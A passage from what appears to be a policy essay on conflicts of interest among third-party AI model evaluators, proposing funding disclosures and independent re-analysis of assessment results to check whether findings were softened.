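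Grantees could settle much of the uncertainty without waiting for the companies. Epoch AI already lists its clients by name, year and project, including xAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that combined such a list with CSET's bands of contribution size, and went a little further, would publish:

- its yearly income from each developer, including money from the developer's foundation, with grants from the fund and the Forum shown separately
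- the budget of the team that evaluates models, not just that of the whole organisation
- the value of free access and computing credits
- any grant application or contract renewal pending with a developer when it published a report on that developer's model
- the number of assessments it completed but did not publish, and who paid for them.

If the fund's four companies supplied less than a tenth of the SecureBio AI team's budget through all these routes, the team could carry on without their money. If they supplied more than half, the pooled grants would do little to make the team independent, because most of the pressure would come from the companies' other funding.

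Income figures alone would not show whether an evaluator had softened a finding. To check, outside scientists would need the full results of its paid and unpaid assessments, with the companies' names removed. They could then write their own conclusions and compare them with the ones the evaluator published.
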